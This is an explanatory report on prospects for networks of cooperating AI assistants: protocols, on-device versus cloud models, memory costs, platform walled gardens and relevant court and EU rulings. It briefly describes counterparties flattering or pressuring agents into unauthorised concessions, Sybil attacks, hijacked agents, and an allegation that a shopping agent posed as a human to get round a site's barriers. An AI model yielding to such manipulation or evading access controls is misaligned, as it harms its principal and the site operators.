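# Networks of AI assistants across devices: whether they will form and what coordination they would need

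## What a network of cooperating assistants would be

A network of cooperating AI assistants is a set of AI systems that deal directly with one another, each acting for a different person or organisation. One person's assistant might ask another's which afternoon its user is free, agree on a price with a shop's AI, or split a bill with several other assistants, and the people would hear only the result.

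People often still carry messages between AI systems. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe how two of them, a professor and a student, work with AI systems that don't communicate with each other. The professor's system sends daily research updates, and the professor picks out something relevant and writes to the student with a question. The student puts the question to a second system, edits the answer and sends it back to the professor.

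### Assistants and their principals

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over several steps, such as searching a calendar and then sending an invitation, instead of only answering. An assistant is an agent that acts for a particular person or organisation, called its principal. This definition applies wherever the computing happens. An assistant on a phone may send every request to a data centre or use an on-device model, which runs on the user's own phone, computer or appliance.

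In practice, an assistant can have more than one principal even before it deals with anyone else's assistant. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. They include Anthropic, the business that built the product, and the user. Claude should also weigh the interests of third parties in a conversation, but it does not act on their behalf.

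Much of what the industry calls multi-agent AI is simpler than a network of cooperating assistants, because one owner runs all the agents. A company that sets forty agents to work on one program can settle any dispute among them by giving an order. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) calls such a session single-principal, and calls a session multi-principal when at least two independent principals have an agent each and no principal has authority over the others' agents. In one of its examples, the agents of a family of three plan a five-day trip, with camping on one wish list and a boutique hotel on another. No family member can decide for the others, so they need an agreement, a rule they fixed beforehand, or an arbiter they all accept. The agents also can't assume that the others are competent and honest, and every family member needs a record of who decided what that they can check for themselves.

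A global network of assistants would serve many principals whose interests only partly agree. In one experiment, discussed further in the history below, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when a weaker model did the selling and for $65 when a stronger one did. Both people wanted the sale but at different prices, and the stronger model got the seller $27 more. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On? (2026)* adds that the other party may flatter or pressure an agent, or invent urgency, to get concessions that its principal never authorised. Companies already sell agents that deal with such people, such as Pine AI's, which disputes bills by telephone.

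### Three meanings of "global network"

The usual name for the idea, "internet of agents", has changed meaning at least once. An early use is by Yu, Shen and Leung (2013), in *From Internet of Things to Internet of Agents*, who complained that two decades of research had produced very few practical systems of many agents and proposed that ordinary users help build and modify them. Pico-Valencia, Holgado-Terriza and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the internet of agents*, credited the idea to that paper and used the phrase for software agents attached to connected objects, such as a garden irrigation system that consults a weather agent about whether to wait for rain. Chen, You and colleagues (2025), in *Internet of Agents*, used the name for a system in which agents built on language models, made by different developers and running on different devices, find one another and form teams in group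 chats. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper, *Internet of Agents*, extended it to an infrastructure for billions of agents, including robots and vehicles.

Whichever of these names is used, a claim that a global network is coming can mean three things, and evidence for one is little help in judging the others.

A network of cooperating assistants can mean a shared protocol, which is an agreed set of message formats and rules that lets separately built systems work together. Two current protocols are A2A (Agent2Agent), which lets one agent find another and hand it a task, and MCP (Model Context Protocol), which lets an agent use tools and data sources. A protocol can spread worldwide even if each company uses it only among its own agents.

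It can also mean one company's ecosystem, in which many assistants deal with one another because the same firm supplies or admits them all. If the owner decides which assistants and services may take part, the network is a walled garden, however many countries it covers. The system that Chen and colleagues built accepts agents from outside developers, but a central server registers every agent, handles every search and routes every message, so whoever runs that server could exclude outside agents.

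The third and most demanding meaning is an open network, in which assistants from different companies can deal with one another without needing any single company's permission. Email works roughly like this. An open network needs a shared protocol, companies that accept messages from strangers, and some reason to trust those messages.

### Two ways for cooperation to fail

Suppose Ana and Ben want to meet, and each one's assistant must pick a place without hearing from the other assistant. In each cell below, the first number is the outcome's value to Ana and the second is its value to Ben.

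| | Ben's assistant picks the café | Ben's assistant picks the library |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's assistant picks the café | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Ana's assistant picks the library | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is a coordination problem. Neither assistant gains by misleading the other, and both cells worth 3 are stable because neither assistant can do better by switching alone. The only difficulty is matching their choices. If they choose differently, then despite meaning well they end up with a coordination failure, a bad joint outcome that the parties could have avoided by matching their actions. One message can prevent this, because once Ana's assistant announces the café, Ben's does best by going there too.

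Now suppose the two principals must split the price of a room, and each assistant states how much the meeting is worth to its principal. The higher the value an assistant states, the larger the share its principal pays.

| | Ben's assistant is honest | Ben's assistant understates |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's assistant is honest | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ana's assistant understates | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both are honest, they get a good room at a fair split. If only one understates, its principal gets the same room almost free while the other pays nearly everything. If both understate, the values they state cover only a poor room. If Ben is honest, understating earns Ana 5 instead of 3; if Ben understates, it earns her 1 instead of 0. Ana therefore does better by understating whatever Ben does. The same holds for Ben, so they get 1 each when they could have had 3. This is a social dilemma, in which each party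 gains by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated. With these numbers, it is a prisoner's dilemma. Taking turns at exploiting each other does not help either, since 5 and 0 average to 2.5, which is less than 3.

Talk alone helps much less in the second game. Ana's assistant can promise honesty and still get a higher payoff by understating. A penalty of more than 2 for understating would remove that advantage, because 5 minus the penalty then falls below 3 and 1 minus the penalty falls below 0, but somebody has to be able to detect the understatement and collect the penalty. A builder who mistakes the first game for the second will install policing when an announcement would have been enough, and one who makes the opposite mistake will rely on messages even though the payoffs reward lying.

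Most real dealings mix the two. Ana may prefer the café and Ben the library, while both would rather meet anywhere than not at all. Innocent failures are also common enough to matter. Chugh and colleagues had a professor's agent arrange a group meeting with the agents of seven teaching assistants. All the agents were honest and ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and each pair talked in a separate conversation. Although every message could get through, they succeeded in two runs out of ten. When one person could not make the proposed time, the agents often failed to settle on another.

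### Earlier attempts

People have tried to build such networks for more than thirty years. *An Overview of KQML* (Finin, McKay and Fritzson, 1992) described the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, which let programs question and inform one another. *KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994) gives a fuller account. The first word of a KQML message gives the type of act, such as a question, an assertion or a command. Other fields name the receiver, the language of the content and the ontology, a formal vocabulary that fixes what the terms mean. To ask for the price of an IBM share, an agent sent an "ask-one" message to a stock server, with the query in a logic language and an ontology named NYSE-TICKS. Special agents called facilitators kept registers and connected agents that had questions with agents that could answer them.

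KQML's message format was general, but KQML software ignored the content of the messages. Two agents could therefore understand each other only if their makers had already given them the same ontology, or ontologies that a program could translate between. Finin and colleagues expected there to be many ontologies rather than one.

Industry took up the approach through the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a non-profit body founded in Geneva in August 1996, whose directors included people from IBM and BT's laboratories. FIPA made its library of message types a standard in December 2002 (FIPA, 2002), but by then the web had developed in a different direction. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the complexity of the standards and their poor fit with web services, which treat each request separately,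 whereas FIPA's agents held long, formal dialogues. In a trial network called Agentcities, even agents that followed the standard needed additional agreements before they could work together.

The Semantic Web was an attempt to put meaning into web pages in a form that programs could read. *The Semantic Web* (Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila, 2001) describes a brother and sister, Pete and Lucy, whose agents arrange their mother's physiotherapy. The agents get the prescription from the doctor's agent, look for well-rated clinics within 20 miles that her insurance covers, and fit the appointments around Pete and Lucy's busy schedules. This works because the clinic's office manager has marked up the clinic's web page so that a program can read which days Dr Hartman works. Pete and Lucy are separate principals, but the story avoids the hard part of coordinating between them by having Lucy's agent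 trust Pete's completely.

Five years later, Shadbolt, Berners-Lee and Hall conceded in *The Semantic Web Revisited* (2006) that the idea "remains largely unrealized". The shopping and auction bots of the day were built by hand for single tasks. Petrova and colleagues say the idea failed because marking up pages was expensive, with no business model to pay for it, and because the agents could not reason well enough to make the effort worthwhile. Simpler markup did spread, probably because search engines rewarded sites for using it. By 2016, more than 31% of web pages carried labels from one shared vocabulary, Schema.org.

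Language models removed the need to formalise everything in advance. An agent built on one can read a message that no one designed a format for because, according to Petrova and colleagues, the meaning has moved from the data into the model. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the source of the bicycle sale, tested this. In December 2025 Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they would sell and buy, and then a Claude agent for each of them traded in a chat channel, with no person stepping in. In the run that counted, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. They did this in plain language, with no negotiation protocol.

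That is strong evidence that understanding is no longer the obstacle. It is much weaker evidence about an open network, since the agents all ran on one company's models and the office supplied the introductions, the identities and the money. In the anniversary essay *Unrethinking the Semantic Web*, Hogan and two of the 2001 authors, Lassila and Hendler, judge the original vision still "just out of reach". They argue that people would need control over their own data and over what their agents may do with it, and that the old problems of finding and combining services will come back. Better models deal with weak reasoning, one of the two reasons for the earlier failure, and make much of the markup unnecessary, but they do not give a company a reason to open its service to other people's agents.

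### Eight people and one meeting

Suppose Ana, Ben and six friends want to meet for two hours next week in a rented room that costs $240. Their assistants come from different companies. Ana's runs on a model on her phone, most of the others run in data centres, and two of the eight use the same model. Ben is free only on Tuesday and Thursday, for a medical reason that the others don't need to know. One friend is short of money.

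A single agent with access to all eight calendars could easily find a meeting time, but most people don't want to hand over their calendar. If every pair of assistants talks separately, there are 28 conversations to keep consistent.

Wang and colleagues name five things that an internet of agents needs: ways to announce and discover abilities, protocols for communication, the matching of tasks to agents, means of reaching consensus and resolving conflicts, and incentives. The eight friends need all of these and several more. In roughly the order in which a builder meets them, the jobs are:

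1. Each friend needs an assistant that is running somewhere, on a device or in a data centre, and that can respond when the others write.
2. The companies behind the eight assistants, and behind the devices and apps they use, have to let them deal with outsiders.
3. Ana's assistant must find Ben's, check that it really acts for Ben, and hand it a request. Without that check one stranger could join under five invented names, which is a Sybil attack: one party posing as many.
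4. The eight must settle on one time and one room, and each must know that the others have settled on the same.
5. They must divide the $240 in a way that gives every assistant a reason to be honest about what its principal wants and can pay.
6. They must avoid the crowd. If thousands of other groups' assistants share a model, data or default settings, they may all try to book the same room for Thursday at six. This is correlated behaviour, and here matching actions is the problem instead of the cure.
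7. One faulty agent, whether incompetent, unavailable, misconfigured, hijacked or malicious, must not be able to wreck the meeting or infect the other seven.
8. Someone must test the whole arrangement before people rely on it, and if Ana's card pays $240 for a room where nobody turns up, someone must be able to find out which assistant went wrong and who owes Ana the money.

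## Where the assistants run and how many devices have them

Ana's assistant is unusual among the eight friends' because its model runs on her phone. Most of the personal assistants that companies launched in late 2026 run in data centres, and people reach them through phones, computers and glasses. A forecast that every device will have an assistant could therefore mean that every device can reach one or that every device can run one. Reaching one requires little more than an internet connection and a messaging app, but running one requires more memory than many devices have, and memory is scarce.

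### Muse, dots and OpenClaw

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. At launch it was open only to adults in the United States, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), although Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) calls it "The World's First Personal AI Agent Built for Everyone". Muse sends email, books travel, fills in forms and negotiates, and people instruct it in its own app or through WhatsApp. A user's agent runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer on a company's server, which also holds the user's data.

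*Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse keeps working after its user closes the app, and that Meta offers a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Meta says Muse has no advertising. *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK* (Levytam, 2026) reported the British launch on 24 November, and Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the EU launch on 7 December.

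OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, assistants inside ChatGPT that each have their own cloud computer (Fried, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*). Voorhees (2026, *OpenAI's Dots*) used one for several days. The conversation stayed in sync between phone and desktop because it was hosted on neither device. At first the dot could not use the files and apps on Voorhees's own computer. A user can grant that access, which lets an agent in a data centre use the personal computer as one of its tools. The access covers only one Mac at a time, and the ChatGPT app has to be open on that Mac.

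OpenAI first offered dots to Pro subscribers and businesses. On 2 December it extended them to the $20 Plus plan worldwide, and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

OpenClaw, by contrast, is free software that people install on their own computer, which keeps the assistant's files and settings and runs its tools. The user supplies the language model. A powerful enough computer can run one locally, but people usually use a model in an AI company's data centre and pay by the amount used. These users control the agent but still depend on the model's supplier. OpenClaw has become popular enough that David Gerard's column *Elon Musk admite que o Grok Bot custa caro demais para operar* (2026) describes Grok Bot, the assistant that Musk's company SpaceX introduced in August, as a response to it.

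### Assistants that come with the device

Phone and computer makers mostly split the work between the device and data centres. As announced in 2024, Apple Intelligence runs a model of about three billion parameters on the device and sends harder requests to Apple's servers. Google offers a small model, Gemini Nano, on some Android phones, while its main Gemini assistant relies on Google's data centres. Microsoft's Copilot also runs in the cloud, although Microsoft has defined a class of Windows PCs, with at least 16 GB of memory, that can run small models locally.

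Speakers have moved towards the cloud. In March 2025 Amazon removed a setting that let some Echo speakers process requests without sending Amazon the recordings. The car assistant Mercedes-Benz announced in January 2025 is built on Google's cloud models. Constantin reports that Meta will bring Muse to its AI glasses, giving wearers another way to reach a virtual machine they already have.

The price of a device usually covers its built-in assistant, and anyone who buys a supported model in a supported country can use it. Many of these assistants do less than Muse or a dot. In September Fried judged that Apple's AI was not really at the agent stage, even with a newly revamped Siri. Built-in assistants do have an advantage over newcomers, because the maker of the operating system decides what an outside assistant can access on the phone, though an EU order now limits that power on Android.

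### Users and devices

More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in the first month and a half after its launch, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The number of accounts overstates use, however. Some weeks after the launch, The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported internal data showing that each week just over 4 million people used Muse in some way and just over 3 million gave it at least one prompt. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) put Grok Bot at 800,000 paid weekly users in early November.

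These numbers are small compared with the number of devices in use. Apple counted more than 2.35 billion of its devices in active use in January 2025, and Google counted three billion for Android in May 2021. Even on those dated figures, Muse has fewer than one weekly user per thousand devices. ChatGPT's voice mode is more widely used, with 250 million weekly users, OpenAI's Adam Fry told reporters (Forlini, 2026, *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*). But people can talk to ChatGPT without asking it to do anything on their behalf, so that figure is weak evidence of how many assistants could deal with other assistants today.

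Serving many more people would be expensive. A chatbot uses computing power when someone asks it a question, but an agent with background tasks also uses it while its owner sleeps. Musk called Grok Bot's costs "unsustainably high relative to revenue" and suggested the company was rationing computing power, so users hit their limits sooner. Fry described dots as "on the compute heavy side" and told Forlini that making them widely available would take a breakthrough in efficiency.

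A month later OpenAI said it had one. In *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026), the company credits more efficient models and a system that sends each task to a suitable model instead of sending everything to its largest. It says GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much on harder everyday tasks as GPT-6 Astra, the model that originally powered every dot. The cheapest plan with a dot fell from $100 a month to $20.

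That is real progress, though $20 may not cover the cost. Forlini also cites a report that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year. When Voorhees tried dots in October, OpenAI was not yet counting their work against subscribers' usage limits, and Voorhees suspected that it allowed only one dot per person to save server capacity. Free and cheap assistants may spread for as long as their makers are willing to lose money on them.

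### What fits on a phone

Running the model on the user's own device would remove most of that server bill. The main obstacle is memory. A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and a device needs them in fast memory to run the model at a useful speed. To find how much memory they take, multiply the number of parameters by the bits used for each one, and divide by eight because a byte has eight bits:

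- 3 billion parameters × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 1.5 GB
- 3 billion parameters × 16 bits ÷ 8 = 6 GB

Reducing the number of bits, which engineers call quantisation, makes the model smaller but somewhat lowers its quality. The model also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the conversation. This matters for an agent, which has to keep track of its instructions, its search results and messages from other assistants.

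Phones have memory on the order of 10 GB, according to *Lever* (2026), shared by the operating system, background services and open apps. *Nexus* (2026) puts the practical limit for a model on an 8 GB phone in daily use below 2.5 GB, or fewer than 5 billion parameters at 4 bits each. Phones therefore have room only for small models. The phone's processor has little effect on a given model's accuracy: in a test reported in *Nexus*, the same model got 70 answers right on a phone and 73 on a server.

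Phones have far more storage than memory, so a designer might keep a larger model in storage and read it into memory as needed. But the phone normally has to go through all the model's parameters to produce each token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Lever* gives a typical storage speed of 5 GB per second. At that speed, reading the 1.5 GB model once takes 0.3 seconds, which limits output to about 3.3 tokens per second. This might be fast enough for a spoken answer, since people listen at about that speed and read at about 4.8 tokens per second, according to research that *EnerInfer* (2026) cites. It may be too slow for an assistant arranging a meeting with seven others, which writes a great deal that its user never reads. A 7-billion-parameter model would run at less than half the speed of the 1.5 GB model.

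Heat and battery set further limits. *EnerInfer* notes that the back of a phone should stay below 42°C for comfort, and *Nexus* found that output slows as the phone warms and the conversation gets longer. In *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026) ran eight models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, an expensive phone. They recommend models of about 3 billion parameters as the best balance of quality and energy use. A more elaborate form of 4-bit quantisation saved memory but almost no energy compared with the standard form.

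Changing the model's design helped more. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts. The one Ehsani and colleagues tested had about 7 billion parameters but used about as much energy as a model with 1 to 2 billion. All 7 billion still had to fit in memory.

### Local or cloud

The best reason to run an assistant locally is privacy. An assistant on Ben's phone can read his calendar and tell the others which two days he is free without revealing the medical reason. A cloud assistant has to send at least part of the calendar to a company's server. Meta says it keeps Muse conversations away from its advertising systems, but Constantin points out that the system's design does not enforce this policy. Meta has promised a confidential version in which it could not see inside the user's workspace.

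The way agents work increases the exposure of personal data. *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* (2026) examines agents that issue a short command, read the result and then decide on the next command. When the model is in the cloud, every result is sent there, so personal content continuously leaves the device.

A local assistant also works without a connection, although while offline it can only prepare for a negotiation with someone else's assistant. Running locally saves the trip to the server, but it isn't always faster, because a phone may generate the answer slowly. Ehsani and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and colleagues, who found that generating text on the device used more of its energy in most cases than fetching the text from a server.

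Small models are also less capable, and some of their weaknesses matter particularly in a network. *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* tested two families of models on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, and found that agents succeeded less often with smaller models. *Less Is More* (2026) describes putting a small model into a mobile game to write hints. Cloud models almost always produce output in the format requested, but the small model did so much less reliably and needed extensive engineering around it. Protocols consist of fixed formats, so a model that often breaks them will need ordinary software to check and repair its messages before they reach another assistant.

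*Beyond Scaling* (2026) argues that small models are good enough for most of what personal agents do, such as calling services, scheduling and summarising. On some benchmarks for tool use and finding information, a 4-billion-parameter model performed comparably to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. The paper acknowledges that small models are still substantially worse at open-ended reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 also dates from January 2025, so matching it is less impressive than it sounds. The argument is still persuasive for chores with a fixed standard of success, such as adding a calendar entry, which is either correct or not.

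The argument is much less persuasive for bargaining, where how capable an assistant needs to be depends on who is on the other side. In the folding-bike sale, the weaker model closed the deal but got its seller much less money than the stronger one did. If Ana's phone can hold only a small model and the landlord's assistant runs on the best one available, she may pay more for the room if she keeps her assistant on her phone for privacy.

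Many designers therefore divide the work between the device and the cloud. *AgBench* (2026) surveys several designs. One system plans in the cloud and acts on the device, another chooses between a device agent and a cloud agent at each step, and a third runs the whole agent on the phone. *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* proposes that a cloud model write a program for the task without seeing the user's data. Wherever the program has to interpret that data, it sends one small question to a local model, such as whether an entry in Ben's calendar looks like something he could move. This method suits reading a calendar better than haggling, which is hard to break into separate questions.

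Protecting privacy this way can slow down responses. *PAAC* (2026) uses a local model to replace personal details with placeholders before a request goes to the cloud. The test used a 4-billion-parameter model on an Apple M4 Pro, a chip for computers rather than phones. For an airline customer-service task, the local work took 47 seconds. The first round of removing details took almost 30 of those seconds because the request contained the customer's full record. That delay would be acceptable to someone planning next week's meeting, but not to someone talking to a smart speaker.

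How much work can move to smaller models depends on the product. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026) examined a working home-automation system by request type and found that smaller models could handle the requests that accounted for 28% of the spending on hosted models without reducing task success. At the step that operates a device, the smaller models' problem was calibration, meaning their confidence did not match how often they were right.

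### The memory shortage

Until recently, builders could expect the memory limit to loosen as each year's cheap phones caught up with the expensive phones of a few years before. That trend reversed in 2026. AI data centres have bought so much memory that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders account for about half of available capacity, according to a forecast by the market researcher IDC reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 3 December 2026).

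IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, to $682. That implies a total increase of about 50% from roughly $455 in 2025. IDC also expects shipments to fall from 1.27 billion phones in 2025 to 953 million in 2027, with no relief until the second half of 2028. Shipments have already begun to fall. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports shipments of 255.3 million phones in the third quarter.

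Cheap phones are the most affected. Manufacturers shipped 533 million phones priced under $200 in 2025, and IDC now expects about 180 million in 2027, down from its previous forecast of 285 million (GeekRadar, *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million*, 2026). Their share of new phones would fall from about 42% to 19%. Keverenge's *The budget Android phone is quietly on its way to extinction* (2026) reports that Android phones under $100 were already disappearing in August. Hunt's *Think PC prices are bad now?* (2026) describes rising memory costs pushing affordable computers off the market as well.

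The shortage is a serious setback for assistants that run on the device, because a manufacturer trying to keep a phone under $200 has a strong reason to leave out the extra gigabytes that a local model needs. It affects cloud assistants much less. Shipments count only new phones, and people who put off buying one can usually still reach Muse through WhatsApp on their old phone. The shortage therefore pushes assistants further towards data centres, which helped to cause it. It also leaves people who can no longer afford a first smartphone without either kind of assistant.

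### Many devices, few operators

If this pattern holds, a network that appears to consist of billions of devices will depend on the servers of a few companies. This would make some coordination easier. If Ana's assistant runs in the cloud, it can answer Ben's even when her phone is off. An operator can confirm that two assistants belong to its own account holders without consulting anyone outside. Four operators would need only six pairwise agreements to connect all their users, however many they had. But an outage or a bad update at one operator can disable or mislead millions of assistants at once.

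Assistants run by the same company may still be unable to communicate with each other. Constantin reports that Muse agents cannot, because Meta isolates each user's virtual machine. OpenAI says it eventually wants teams of dots to work together, but the teams Voorhees describes would each belong to one user and work only for that user. If Ana and Ben both had Muse, their assistants might run in the same data centre and still have to arrange the meeting by email.

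## Whether platform owners will let assistants deal with one another

If Ana and Ben both have Muse, Meta decides whether their assistants can talk directly. If Ana has Muse and Ben has a dot, Meta and OpenAI both have to allow it, and the apps and websites the assistants use may still block them. An open network could save people a lot of time and money, but some of the companies that would have to open their systems stand to lose from it. So far, courts and regulators have done more to open phones and websites to outside assistants than anyone has done to open the assistants to one another.

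### What an open network could save

Suppose a band has booked the room that the eight friends want for Thursday at six. Moving to another evening would cost the band $8 in inconvenience, and the room is worth $15 to the friends. Any payment between $8 and $15 would leave both sides better off. But first the friends have to find out who has the room, write to the band, agree on a price and pay it. If that takes each side time worth $5, the $10 cost is more than the $7 gain, and nobody tries. If two assistants can do the same work for ten cents each, the deal leaves a gain of $6.80.

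Transaction costs are the costs of finding, negotiating and enforcing a deal. Ronald Coase argued that if these costs were low enough, a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict without a regulator. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, argues that AI agents could make them that low. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one of its examples, the agents of people on a street ask a delivery truck for a fee to cover its diesel fumes, and the truck's agent works out whether to pay or take another route. In another, the agents of 10,000 residents agree on a single price for accepting a factory's extra pollution. Residents rarely do this today because organising 10,000 people costs too much.

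Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, make a similar argument about ordinary markets. An agent can ask many sellers for quotes at once and keep several negotiations going for months, because running it costs little. It could start bargaining over a summer 2027 rental in January 2026. It could also stop its user from signing a phone contract that doesn't suit how they use their phone, a mistake that phone companies now profit from.

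Users may not get the savings from cheaper deals. Shahidi and colleagues recall that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely didn't. Sellers may respond to agents by making prices harder to compare, or by learning more precisely what each buyer will pay. Krier accepts that courts would still have to enforce the agreements and that somebody must first decide who holds which right. The friends have to pay if the band has a right to its booking, but they may not have to if the room's owner can reassign the room freely. A poor farmer who needs cash now might also sell a right to pollute for a low price.

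The larger gap in the argument is that it depends on the band's assistant accepting a message from a stranger. Krier expects competition to produce assistants that serve their users, since a dissatisfied customer can switch. Krier also considers network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it, far weaker for assistants than for social media. That is doubtful for an assistant used mainly to reach other people's assistants, though it is reasonable for one that writes reports, which are just as good if nobody else has an assistant.

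### The case for a walled garden

*The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes unscripted from unrestricted communication. Communication between assistants is unscripted if they can handle requests that nobody designed a form for, and unrestricted if they may deal with whomever they like. Better models make unscripted communication possible, but whether it is unrestricted depends on who controls the assistants. The paper, which comes from Microsoft Research, lists Microsoft, Apple, Google and Meta among the firms that could build walled gardens.

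Platform owners already have huge numbers of users. They could give assistants away and limit whom the assistants deal with, much as the owners of phone operating systems decide which apps enter their stores. Meta did something like this in March 2025, when it gave businesses on Facebook and Instagram free basic service agents that only users of Meta's platforms could reach.

A shop has its own reasons to prefer an assistant it controls. Shahidi and colleagues call an agent that the customer brings a "bring-your-own" agent, and one that the shop provides a "bowling-shoe" agent, after the shoes that bowling alleys lend out. Admitting the customer's agent saves the shop computing costs and some liability, but the shop loses information about how customers behave and some of its power to steer them towards profitable products. An assistant that ignores advertisements is a serious threat to a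 company that earns much of its money from advertising.

Meta plans to take a cut of the transactions that Muse carries out, which gives it mixed incentives. The fee is easiest to collect when Meta controls the channel between buyer and seller, so it has a reason to keep deals within its own system. But Meta earns the fee only when a deal happens, so it also has a reason to let in as many sellers as possible. It might admit most outsiders and charge them, which would be more useful to Ana than a closed system but would still let Meta decide who takes part.

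These restrictions also benefit users. Suppose an assistant offers Ana a room for $240 on behalf of a landlord who doesn't exist. A company that admits assistants one by one can check that assistant beforehand, expel it after a complaint and refund Ana. Rothschild and colleagues list this kind of screening among the benefits of walled gardens, along with easier search, ratings and insurance against an agent's mistakes. An open network has to provide these benefits some other way, and it also needs many companies and governments to agree on standards.

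These benefits are a good argument for having somebody check assistants and compensate victims, but a much weaker one for giving that job to a company that sells a competing assistant. An independent insurer, for example, could cover deals between assistants from many companies. Rothschild and colleagues themselves expect such go-betweens to survive in an open network, where customers could easily switch between them, which would lower their profits. In a walled garden, the owner can use its position to charge high fees. A person may also end up with work and personal assistants that can't coordinate with each other.

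### Getting in through screens made for people

*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) argues that platform owners won't be able to keep assistants out. Programs normally exchange data through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that a service offers to other software. A company that wants to keep its users can refuse to offer an API or make it expensive to connect to. Agents weaken both defences. They can write code that translates one company's data format into another's, which makes connecting much cheaper. Where there is no API, they can read the website and click its buttons like a person.

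Agents have become good at using websites. Marro and Torr report that the best success rate on WebArena, a test in which agents carry out tasks on realistic websites, rose from 8.87% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for people. But the WebArena sites are copies that researchers run for the test, and they aren't set up to keep agents out. The score therefore measures only whether agents can use a website. Companies that want to block agents can do more than make their pages confusing. Marro and Torr mention measures such as terms of service that ban automated access and a Cloudflare product that sends suspected AI crawlers through pages of nonsense.

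ByteDance met such resistance in China. In December 2025, it and the phone maker ZTE released a trial phone on which ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, could operate other companies' apps by reading the screen and tapping. Within days, users reported that WeChat was logging them out, and Alibaba's shopping and payment apps blocked the assistant too. Doubao's capable model and a phone built to accommodate it did not help once the apps refused to serve the user's account. ByteDance then switched off Doubao's ability to operate WeChat and restricted its use in financial apps and some games.

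Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 to block Comet, a browser whose assistant logs into customers' Amazon accounts, looks at products and starts purchases. According to Jones Day (2026), Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get round technical barriers. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling. On 9 March 2026 a district judge issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues.

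On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, lifted the ban. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Amazon had relied on two anti-hacking laws, one federal and one Californian, which both apply to someone who "accesses" a computer without authorisation. The court held that when a customer gives Comet a task on Amazon, the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. Ravia and Hammer's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Shopping Agent* (2026) reports that the court described the assistant as "a tool, not a person". Amazon asked the court to intervene again and lost on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

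The ruling is a substantial but limited win for outside assistants. The judges decided that Amazon was unlikely to win its claims under those two laws and sent the case back to the lower court. They did not order Amazon to make its website work for Comet. Amazon can still try to detect and block assistants technically, as the Chinese apps did, and a company that bans agents in its terms of service might sue for breach of contract.

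Even if its owner doesn't resist, a website limits what two assistants can do together. A caterer's contact form might ask for a date and a number of guests. If Ana's assistant wants to ask whether the price falls when the friends collect the food themselves, somebody at the caterer has to read the question and reply. Rothschild and colleagues point out that agents that imitate human users can send only what existing forms accept. Ana's and Ben's assistants can do more by email, which carries any text. But email has no way to show that a message comes from an assistant with authority to act for Ben, or to keep track of a task that takes several days.

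Marro and Torr also warn that lock-in could return at the level of the assistants. If most people reach shops through two or three assistants, the companies behind them can demand favourable terms and send customers to the shops that pay. Amazon's control over its shoppers would then pass to Perplexity or, more likely, to a larger company.

### The EU's order on Android

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give other companies' assistants access to Android equal to that of its own assistant, Gemini. The order applies the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that places special duties on the largest platforms. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android device, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

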